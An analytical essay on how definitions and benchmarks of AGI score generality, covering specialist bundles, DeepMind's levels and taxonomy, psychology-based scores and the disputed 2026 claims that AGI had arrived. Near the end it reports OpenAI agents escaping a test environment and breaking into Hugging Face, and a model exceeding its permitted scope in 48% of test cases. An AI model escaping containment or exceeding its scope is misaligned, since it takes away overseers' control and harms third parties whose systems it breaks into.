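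The statistics can't settle whether generality is one capacity, but a definition of AGI doesn't require an answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence by the breadth of goals and environments a system can handle, without assuming a unified capacity behind it. On that view, many separate skills could make a system general, as long as it has them when someone asks for them.

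### Specialists with a dispatcher

If the skills can be separate, they might also belong to separate systems. Suppose someone puts the three AlphaZero players, for chess, shogi and Go, into one box with a program that recognises the board and runs the right player. The box can play three games, but it can't learn checkers. If it also contains AlphaZero's training method, someone can give it the rules of checkers and it will produce a new player. This makes the box considerably more general, even though each player in it still plays only one game.

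Drexler proposed a much larger version of this idea, called *comprehensive AI services*, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. To develop a service, they interpret a request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test it, and then monitor and upgrade the result. A manager who asked for an audit would get it from existing services that read invoices and check ledgers, plus a new one if needed. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) explains that the comprehensive range of services fills the role that generality has in AGI.

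This claim depends on the services that develop new services. The collection needs them to handle unforeseen projects without a programmer stepping in, as Adams and colleagues require of a general system. However, Drexler expected people to guide the process, and the more they have to design each new service themselves, the less of the generality comes from the machines.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide into separable parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. He also argued that people use mostly the same faculties for most tasks, and that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient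 to build those faculties into one system. Finally, whatever combines the services for a new task needs a broad understanding of the world, so it would look much like the general agent it was meant to replace.

Ngo accepted that an AGI might have many parts. He objected to the requirement that people specify, or even understand, what each part does and how it connects to the others, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to perform better. Ngo thought Drexler would probably answer that the dispatcher can itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree only about whether this arrangement could compete with a unified agent.

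Language models have so far supported Ngo's point about shared faculties. One network trained on text could handle translation, programming and legal research, so developers did not build a separate service for each. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model still fitted AI's development quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

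Goldfeder and colleagues note that some models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, so even a "single" model can contain specialists and a dispatcher. Counting the parts is therefore a poor way to decide whether something is one system, even though some forecasting questions require a single unified one. It is more useful to ask who assigns the work. A collection of specialists is general for the manager's purposes if she can state the goal in a few sentences and get the finished work back. If she has to choose a specialist for each step and explain to each what the others have done, she is supplying much of the generality herself.

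Today's teams of agents come close to that arrangement, but they usually consist of general models with different instructions. When Claude Fable 5.2 led a team of agents in writing an operating system, the work divided into bounded tasks, as Drexler would expect, but the coordinator was a general model, as Ngo would expect. All the work belonged to one software project, so it doesn't show how a team would handle a year of unrelated projects.

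Even unrelated projects can share facts. During the office move, the worker learns that the landlord is keeping the deposit on the old building. Months later, while auditing the subsidiary that held the lease, she sees the deposit listed as an asset and knows the entry is wrong. In a team of agents, the one that handled the move would have to record the fact, and someone would have to realise that the auditing agent needs it. An agent that starts with a short brief may struggle to notice what the brief leaves out. Researchers could measure how often such facts are missed by giving the same projects to one agent and to a team with the same budget, and planting in each project a few facts that matter only in another.

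## How do definitions of AGI score generality?

To decide whether a system is AGI, an evaluator needs a list of tests and a rule for combining the results. Either the list or the rule can hide the faults that matter most when a system spends a year on unrelated projects.

The *rigid assistant* can do almost any office job from a written brief but can't change course. When the landlord delays the new building, it sends the movers on the old date. When the director starts judging the newsletter by how many subscribers open it, it keeps running prize draws. The *bundle* is a set of a thousand programs, each built by engineers for a different job. Each program does its own job well, but the engineers have to write another one for any new job. The rigid assistant fails at re-planning and at accepting a new metric, while the bundle fails at retasking. A definition based on generality should mark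 both down.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that AGI requires both generality and performance. Their grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, with a row for each level of performance. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

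Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because these systems were Competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, was the closest match to many older ideas of AGI.

That level is harder to reach than it sounds, because the comparison includes only people who have the skill. The office worker's audit would be compared with auditors' work, and she would probably fall below the median. Whether she counts as Competent overall depends on the mix of specialist tasks, like audits, and everyday ones, like writing a clear email. Morris and colleagues did not supply a list of tasks, and acknowledged that nobody could classify systems unambiguously without a standard one.

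The bundle doesn't belong in the general column, however many jobs it covers, because systems in that column must be able to learn new skills. The rigid assistant is harder to exclude. If 30 of 100 test tasks involve a change of plan and it fails all 30, it can still be Competent on the other 70, which counts as "most" of the tasks. If no task involves a change of plan, the test won't reveal the fault.

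Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) start from this grid in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, but object that generality comes in degrees rather than being a yes-or-no property. They argue that people need to know how general an agent is to forecast its effects. The criticism is fair, because the grid puts a system competent at 55% of tasks in the same cell as one competent at 95%.

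Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale from 0 to 5 instead. An agent at level 1 has mastered a single task, and one at level 2 a family of related tasks. Level 3 covers several domains that need different abilities, level 4 most human cognitive domains, and level 5 all of them. They place AlphaGo at level 1, a Waymo driverless car at level 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3. Claude shares a level with ChatGPT-3.5 even though it could use tools to operate a computer, so this scale is also coarse where most language models fall. It sets no percentile for "mastery", so it leaves more to the evaluator's judgement than the grid does.

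Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate scale for the complexity of an agent's goals is more helpful for finding the rigid assistant's fault. An agent reaches level 3 by breaking a goal into subgoals, and level 4 by balancing and sequencing many of them. The Waymo car scores 4 here but only 2 for generality, because it constantly adjusts its route but can only drive. The rigid assistant should score higher for generality than for goal complexity. An evaluator could still miss its fault, because the descriptions of the levels don't mention adapting to new circumstances, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss it in their text.

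### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on what systems can do, regardless of how they work inside, and that money offers a possible measure. But they point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. Laws or public opinion might also keep a capable system out of use, so it would never earn anything. They think the charter's threshold best matches Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Competent.

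Paid work often involves delays and changed instructions, so the rigid assistant would do worse than people in many jobs. A system that needs human help whenever a supplier is late is hardly "highly autonomous". Evaluators using the charter's definition should therefore detect a failure to re-plan, provided they assess whole jobs and not just separate tasks.

The charter's definition is weaker on retasking. It refers to "systems" and does not require any one of them to do more than one job. If the bundle's thousand jobs made up most of the economy's valuable work, the bundle could qualify. Its dependence on engineers would not count against it when it was tested, though it might later stop qualifying because the economy keeps creating new jobs.

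### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult. To count as AGI, a system must have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as that person and be at least as good at them. Their definition leaves out economic value. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

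To make their definition of AGI testable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, a hierarchy with the common factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as remembering a story at the bottom. They chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10%, and described tasks that anyone can use to test a system by hand. A total score of 100% counts as AGI.

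| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
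| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

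The ten abilities also overlap, so one weakness can lower several scores. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. They infer that the models' remaining trouble with reasoning came mostly from poor vision. If so, a model with poor vision would lose points for visual processing, reasoning and the visual part of working memory.

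GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is the best-known result. The model did not change after training and, according to Khoja and Hiscott, started each session afresh. Developers can compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues call that a "capability contortion". They argue that it is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

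It is unclear how the definition should score an agent that saves notes and reads them the next morning. Such an agent could name the person it met yesterday, and the definition is meant to test whether a system can do the tasks. But an evaluator who dismisses the notes as a contortion would give the agent no credit. Up to a tenth of the total score depends on this decision. The same dispute about whether memory counts as part of the system arose over ARC-AGI-3.

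The rigid assistant would score very well under this definition. Planning is worth 1% of the total, and the conditions in its example task, the trip in the table, never change. Adaptation is worth another 1%, and its example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. GPT-5 got full marks for planning and none for adaptation, although several models have matched people on the card test when it is presented as text.

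Part of accepting a new metric is scored as memory. In one example, the system has to format a balance sheet to a new standard discussed earlier in the week. This belongs to associative memory, which is worth 4%. If the rigid assistant got no marks for adaptation or associative memory but full marks for everything else, it would still score 95%. The milestone Khoja and Hiscott forecast is a score above 95%, so a system that can't change course could come within a point of it.

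The bundle would lose more, because on-the-spot reasoning requires solving problems that nobody prepared it for, and memory storage includes learning a new procedure.

### Should a strength make up for a weakness?

Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% yet be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

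Another remedy is a different kind of average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages known as power means. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, the power mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest scores pull the result down.

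| Scores in ten abilities | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Nine at 60%, one at 10% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Nine at 60%, one at 0% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary mean gives these three systems nearly the same score. The geometric mean separates them, but the step from 0% to 10% in one ability adds 50 points to the overall score.

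Fourati averages the results over every value of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. This *coherence score* is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5's ordinary mean was 58%, one percentage point above its total in the table of abilities.

The 24% coherence score depends heavily on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0%, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks. Replacing zeros with 1% of full marks instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence score to about 36%. The tests are far too coarse to distinguish 1% from a millionth, so they provide no basis for preferring either replacement.

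Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. The puzzles also don't test hearing or memory from one day to the next, both of which help lower the coherence score.

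A geometric mean is also flawed in principle, because it is zero whenever one ability scores zero, while a zero rules out generality only if nothing else the system has can make up for the missing ability. A blind auditor would score zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, yet she may be as easy to retask as any sighted colleague, because she can get the information in other ways, such as through software that reads documents aloud. A system that kept nothing from one day to the next, not even notes, would have no way to make up for its lack of memory during a two-month office move.

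Fourati's method is better than addition at exposing the rigid assistant, if evaluators also apply it within each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% when Fourati takes the geometric mean of its five parts, mostly because of the zero for card sorting. If the rigid assistant failed only card sorting, its reasoning score would be 90% by addition and about 25% by the geometric mean. The result again depends on what replaces the zero, and on how finely reasoning is divided into parts.

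*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes passing marks instead of an average. It sorts tests into families, such as memory, tool use and social interaction, and takes an agent's worst result in each. The agent reaches a level only if that result meets the passing mark in every family. If one family tested changes of plan, the rigid assistant would not reach the level, whatever its other strengths. But much depends on where the marks are set, since high ones in every family would also exclude most people.

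### DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework that does not give a single total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

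Executive functions are the abilities that direct behaviour towards a goal. Nothing in the other definitions comes as close to what the rigid assistant lacks. They include planning, *inhibitory control* (holding back a habitual response when it no longer suits the goal) and *cognitive flexibility* (switching between tasks or ways of thinking). They also include setting and maintaining goals and resolving conflicts between them. The assistant needs inhibitory control to stop running prize draws, just as the overtrained rats needed it to stop pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

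Two other parts of the taxonomy are relevant to changing goals. Memory includes forgetting, defined as removing outdated or irrelevant information. Language models fail at this when they keep using a detail that the user has withdrawn. Problem solving includes breaking a problem into subgoals and carrying out a plan.

The comparison with people has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in difficulty and format.
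2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile.

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test a human sample, so a score of 60% in their scheme doesn't show how many people would do better. In a DeepMind profile, the same score would mean that 40% of the people tested did better. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness, and that a system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

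Few people would be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed the usual bell curve, it would be one in 11. So this standard is stricter than matching a typical adult, who would be below the median in some faculties.

The profile would prevent excellent mathematics from making up for poor executive functions. But evaluators still have to combine task scores within each faculty, and strong results on some tasks can hide weak results on others. The rigid assistant might plan and maintain its goals so well that it scores above the median for executive functions despite its inflexibility. Evaluators could prevent this by reporting cognitive flexibility separately.

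Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a product's parts work and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. An agent's saved notes would then count as memory. They accept the drawback that a better harness makes the same model look more intelligent. Their framework doesn't clearly expose the bundle, though the bundle should score low on learning if the tests require new skills.

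Nobody has shown how well such a profile predicts performance at work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how each faculty relates to real tasks, and that companies should also test systems on the work they intend to give them. In *CogBattery*, sorting tasks into psychologists' categories barely helped to predict how language models would do on them. If that is also true of the leading models, a good score on one test of flexibility may not carry over to another test, let alone to real work such as an audit.

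### The benchmark competition

DeepMind's framework was published without most of the tests it needs, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. The company then ran a competition to get more tests with Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), invited people to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The $200,000 in prizes included $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants had a month, until 16 April, to submit their tests.

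The competition produced new tests of executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is by one of two entrants who submitted a benchmark for metacognition and another for executive functions, and won a prize for the latter. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes another entry for executive functions, the Optimizer Benchmark. Its author says the contest was held because it is difficult to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching patterns from its training data.

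The announcement asked entrants to try their tests on leading AI models, which covers only the first of the framework's three stages. A representative sample of adults also has to take the tests before anyone can use them to place a system at the 50th or 99th percentile.

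## Has AGI arrived, as some said in 2026?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. They wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would one day see ChatGPT and its rivals as the first examples of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could be programmed for general use.

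They argue that a narrow system, even one trained on many tasks, can do only those its engineers thought of, whereas a language model can attempt a task that someone has just described. Their example is a puzzle about "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". A user can state the rule and ask for more pairs, even if no developer planned for the puzzle. Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task for these models, meaning that mastering it makes much broader abilities possible. He accepts that people are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music.

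This is a good argument that language models are easy to retask. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in words, with measurable results. An office move takes months of action and can't be completed by writing an answer. Marcus (2023) responded in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* by recalling that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

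### The argument from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a broader case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. In their view it does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

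Chen and colleagues then argue that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence as people. We infer that someone understands from her conversation and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head, and no single test is decisive. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They place the leading models of early 2026 at the second level. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people.

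Comparing AI with people effectively answers anyone who expects an AGI to know everything. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that an eight-year-old could surely do some trivial things that the newest model could not. He is probably right, but a definition that requires success at "almost all" tasks allows some failures, so the dispute is over how many and how much they matter.

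### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded beforehand, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

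Both companies had a commercial motive for their claims. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that the same post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, but these statements add no evidence beyond the test results behind them.

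Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but criticises Marcus for changing his standard. Marcus had helped to write the definition of AGI based on ten psychological abilities, but now pointed to the ten tasks of his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair, since most adults would lose the bet if they took the AI's place.

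AGI Society tried to supply the missing standard by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested it on some of the other proposed abilities. The comparison is useful, but it has no rule for combining the results, so it can't settle whether Astra is AGI.

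The answer depends on the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined whether five families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or efficient learning did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

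These verdicts relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the one about learning has not held up well. For that verdict, Aguilera Briones cited the best competition entry of 2025, which solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give people who define intelligence by learning a much better reason to say that AGI has arrived, although nobody has measured how much the model knew beforehand.

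### Which objections have later results overtaken?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* article that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments. They argued that benchmarks isolate particular skills, so high scores show little about how a system copes with novelty, uncertainty or shifting objectives. They supported this with claims about the systems of early 2026, and several of those claims no longer hold.

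| Claim in early 2026 | Later evidence | Does the claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's solutions to open mathematics problems mostly recombine known techniques, and some of the problems were merely obscure | Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the famous Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Zvi reported | Obscurity no longer explains AI's success |
| Models struggle with long tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 led other agents through eight days of work on an operating system | Not for software |
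| High scores show little about novelty | GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of a hidden set of games with unfamiliar rules | Much weaker for small, self-contained tasks |
| High scores show little about shifting objectives | GPT-5.5 still solved most mathematics problems after the user's requests had kept changing, but fewer than when each came in a single message | Partly |
| Models depend on people to check and correct their work | None of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task in November | Yes, for much professional work |

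Marcus himself said that Astra looked like a genuine advance, in a first reaction that gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He was pleased that it explicitly built and used symbolic models of the world in some of its most impressive work, an approach he had long recommended. Its use of these models weakens the reply's description of such systems as "statistical approximation", at least for Astra.

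The reply also cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is poor evidence about generality, because even a very capable system has little effect on the economy until companies reorganise their work around it. The need for correction is a better argument, because a manager who has to find the errors in every audit has not handed over the whole job.

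### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the definition itself. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagined a table that lists a good reply to anything a person could type. The table would pass every typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who filled it in. He concluded that intelligence can't be just a matter of behaviour.

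No such table could exist, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10<sup>148</sup> possible messages of 100 characters, and the visible universe contains only roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin grants this but says it misses the point, because once we accept that some unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how big it must be is an open question. He thinks language models show that it can be quite small. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

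The objection works against defining *intelligence* by behaviour, but it has less bearing on generality. A complete table would have enormous range, whatever it lacked. The objection also gives us no reason to think that Astra looks up its answers, since no table that could fit in a computer would have entries for hidden games with unfamiliar rules. An evaluator can rule out stored answers by inventing the task after the system is built. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes this in its Turing-AGI Test, where a judge can design any task and the system doesn't learn of it in advance.

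Maudlin's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that what we can infer from someone's performance depends on what else we know about them. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if she knows that many people have been making imitation apples. If an accountant audits well, we expect her to notice a missing attachment, because people who can audit well can nearly always do that too. We have much less reason to expect this of a model, as the ones that advised walking to the car wash showed.

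Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to give a confident rating anyway. Someone who saw only the matching ratings would wrongly expect the models to be cautious when the evidence is doubtful. We can still infer general intelligence from behaviour, as Chen and colleagues propose, but we need to test a machine in many more situations than we would a person.

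In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that no behaviour could ever be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. Feser compares computers to stage magicians, whose methods can only simulate magic, however good the show. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this kind of criticism prescriptive, because it demands that a system be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. Feser's argument concerns whether machines really think, but a manager could give a simulated auditor the same work as a real one if it found every error the real one would.

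### Must a general system choose its own goals?

Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues had conceded that language models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. But they said intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source that answers accurately but only when asked.

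Conner thought this reply needed much more argument. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggested that LLMs might lack the ability to decide what is worth doing, which a truly new situation requires because nobody has specified the task. If the user always decides, the commenter argued, the general intelligence belongs to the user and the system is only a versatile tool. On this view, the oracle is a poor comparison because people believed that a god with its own purposes spoke through it.

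Both sides use "autonomy" for abilities that can exist separately. *Choosing final goals* means deciding what to aim for, such as moving the company to a new building. *Setting subgoals* means working out what that aim requires, such as ordering the internet line early. *Acting unprompted* means starting something without being asked, such as rebooking the movers when the landlord's email arrives.

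Retasking doesn't require a system to choose final goals, because the manager supplies them. A system that insisted on its own would be harder to retask. It does have to set subgoals, since the manager describes the project in a few sentences and leaves the system to work out the rest. Setting subgoals covers most of what Conner asks for. If the new building burns down, the office worker starts looking for another, which is a new goal but still serves the move. If the fire makes her think the company should stay where it is, she can tell her manager and let him decide.

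Re-planning also requires subgoals and some initiative. An oracle might produce an excellent revised plan, but only after the manager had noticed the landlord's message and asked for one. If something went wrong every week, the manager would be doing a good part of the re-planning. A harness can spare the manager this work by running the model whenever an email arrives, or once an hour, to check whether the plan still works. The model can then re-plan without choosing a final goal. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that general intelligence doesn't need self-chosen ends, but a system that only answers questions can't do everything the office worker does.

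Current systems can clearly set subgoals. A reply on Leiter Reports points out that reasoning models write them down, track them and return to them when another approach fails. It adds that researchers have built experimental agents that develop their own goals, but that companies avoid this in their products because unpredictable goals would be a safety risk. If so, the lack of self-chosen goals reflects what companies want to release more than what the technology can do.

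Agents have also set subgoals that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commenter on Daily Nous had dismissed earlier stories of rebellious models as chatbots imitating human writing, but that explanation doesn't fit this incident. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to The Tribune, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, but anyone who makes independence from instructions a condition of AGI would have to count it as a step backwards.

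### Does slow learning count against generality?

Children learn a word from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi was unconvinced, and argued on Daily Nous that the difference in data is so large that it must reflect a difference in kind, with infants recognising patterns while models rely on quantity.

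The chess comparison holds for skills a system already has but not for new projects, because someone who needs ten years to learn each job can't complete three unrelated ones in a year. Years of training on large amounts of data before release don't reduce a system's range, provided it can then learn each new project in the time available. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the typical person who finished a level.

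Astra used far more resources to do so than a human player does. Its best run cost about 340 dollars a game, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the price of running a model also covers chips and staff. A commenter on Leiter Reports would compare people and machines only if they used equal energy and space, and likened the present comparison to firing a projectile from a cannon and claiming to have matched a bird. Equal energy is a sensible condition for comparing efficiency, but a high price limits how often people will use a system without reducing the variety of work it can do.

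The need for data also helps to predict where a system will fail. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs the blog, reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges' written opinions give legal reasons but leave out the policy or political preferences that also influence some decisions, so a model trained on the opinions isn't exposed to them. Others in the discussion replied that this was ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and that developers could train a model to reason more as judges do. Both replies are plausible, but the practical problem remains. An office also has unwritten reasons for its decisions, and a new employee can learn them by watching a few meetings.

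### One system or several?

Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had found the proof and Astra only formalised it. The proof is therefore only weak evidence for the claim that Astra was AGI, although it is good evidence of what OpenAI can build.

AGI Society's own comparison also uses evidence from earlier GPT models, labeled as such, for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. This is a reasonable inference for conversation, an ability that newer models usually keep, but it is not a test of Astra.

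Chen and colleagues' argument has a similar weakness, because it concerns "current LLMs" as a group. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, while one of the olympiad gold medals came from an enhanced version of Google's Gemini. A group of models could meet every requirement even if no single model did. This probably makes little difference on written tasks, where the leading models' abilities overlap heavily, but it matters more elsewhere. In the tests with a simulated two-arm robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, so a list of the best results in each field would not describe any single existing system.

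One commenter on Leiter Reports doubts that there is any definite "it" to credit with AGI. The commenter sees the lines between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with the same model, as largely a product of marketing. The lines are partly a matter of convention, but the practical test for a team of specialists also works for models. Several models count as one system if the manager can hand over every project without choosing between them. Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model did not form such a system for any customer in September. The claim that AGI arrived with Astra therefore has to rest on Astra's own record, which was excellent on unfamiliar games and mathematics but much weaker on professional work that nobody corrected.

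## How does requiring generality change AI forecasts?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey in which AI researchers' answers to two similar-sounding questions were 69 years apart. The first asked when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would be reached, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second asked about *full automation of labour*, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the survey asked respondents to consider what was feasible, not what companies would adopt. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

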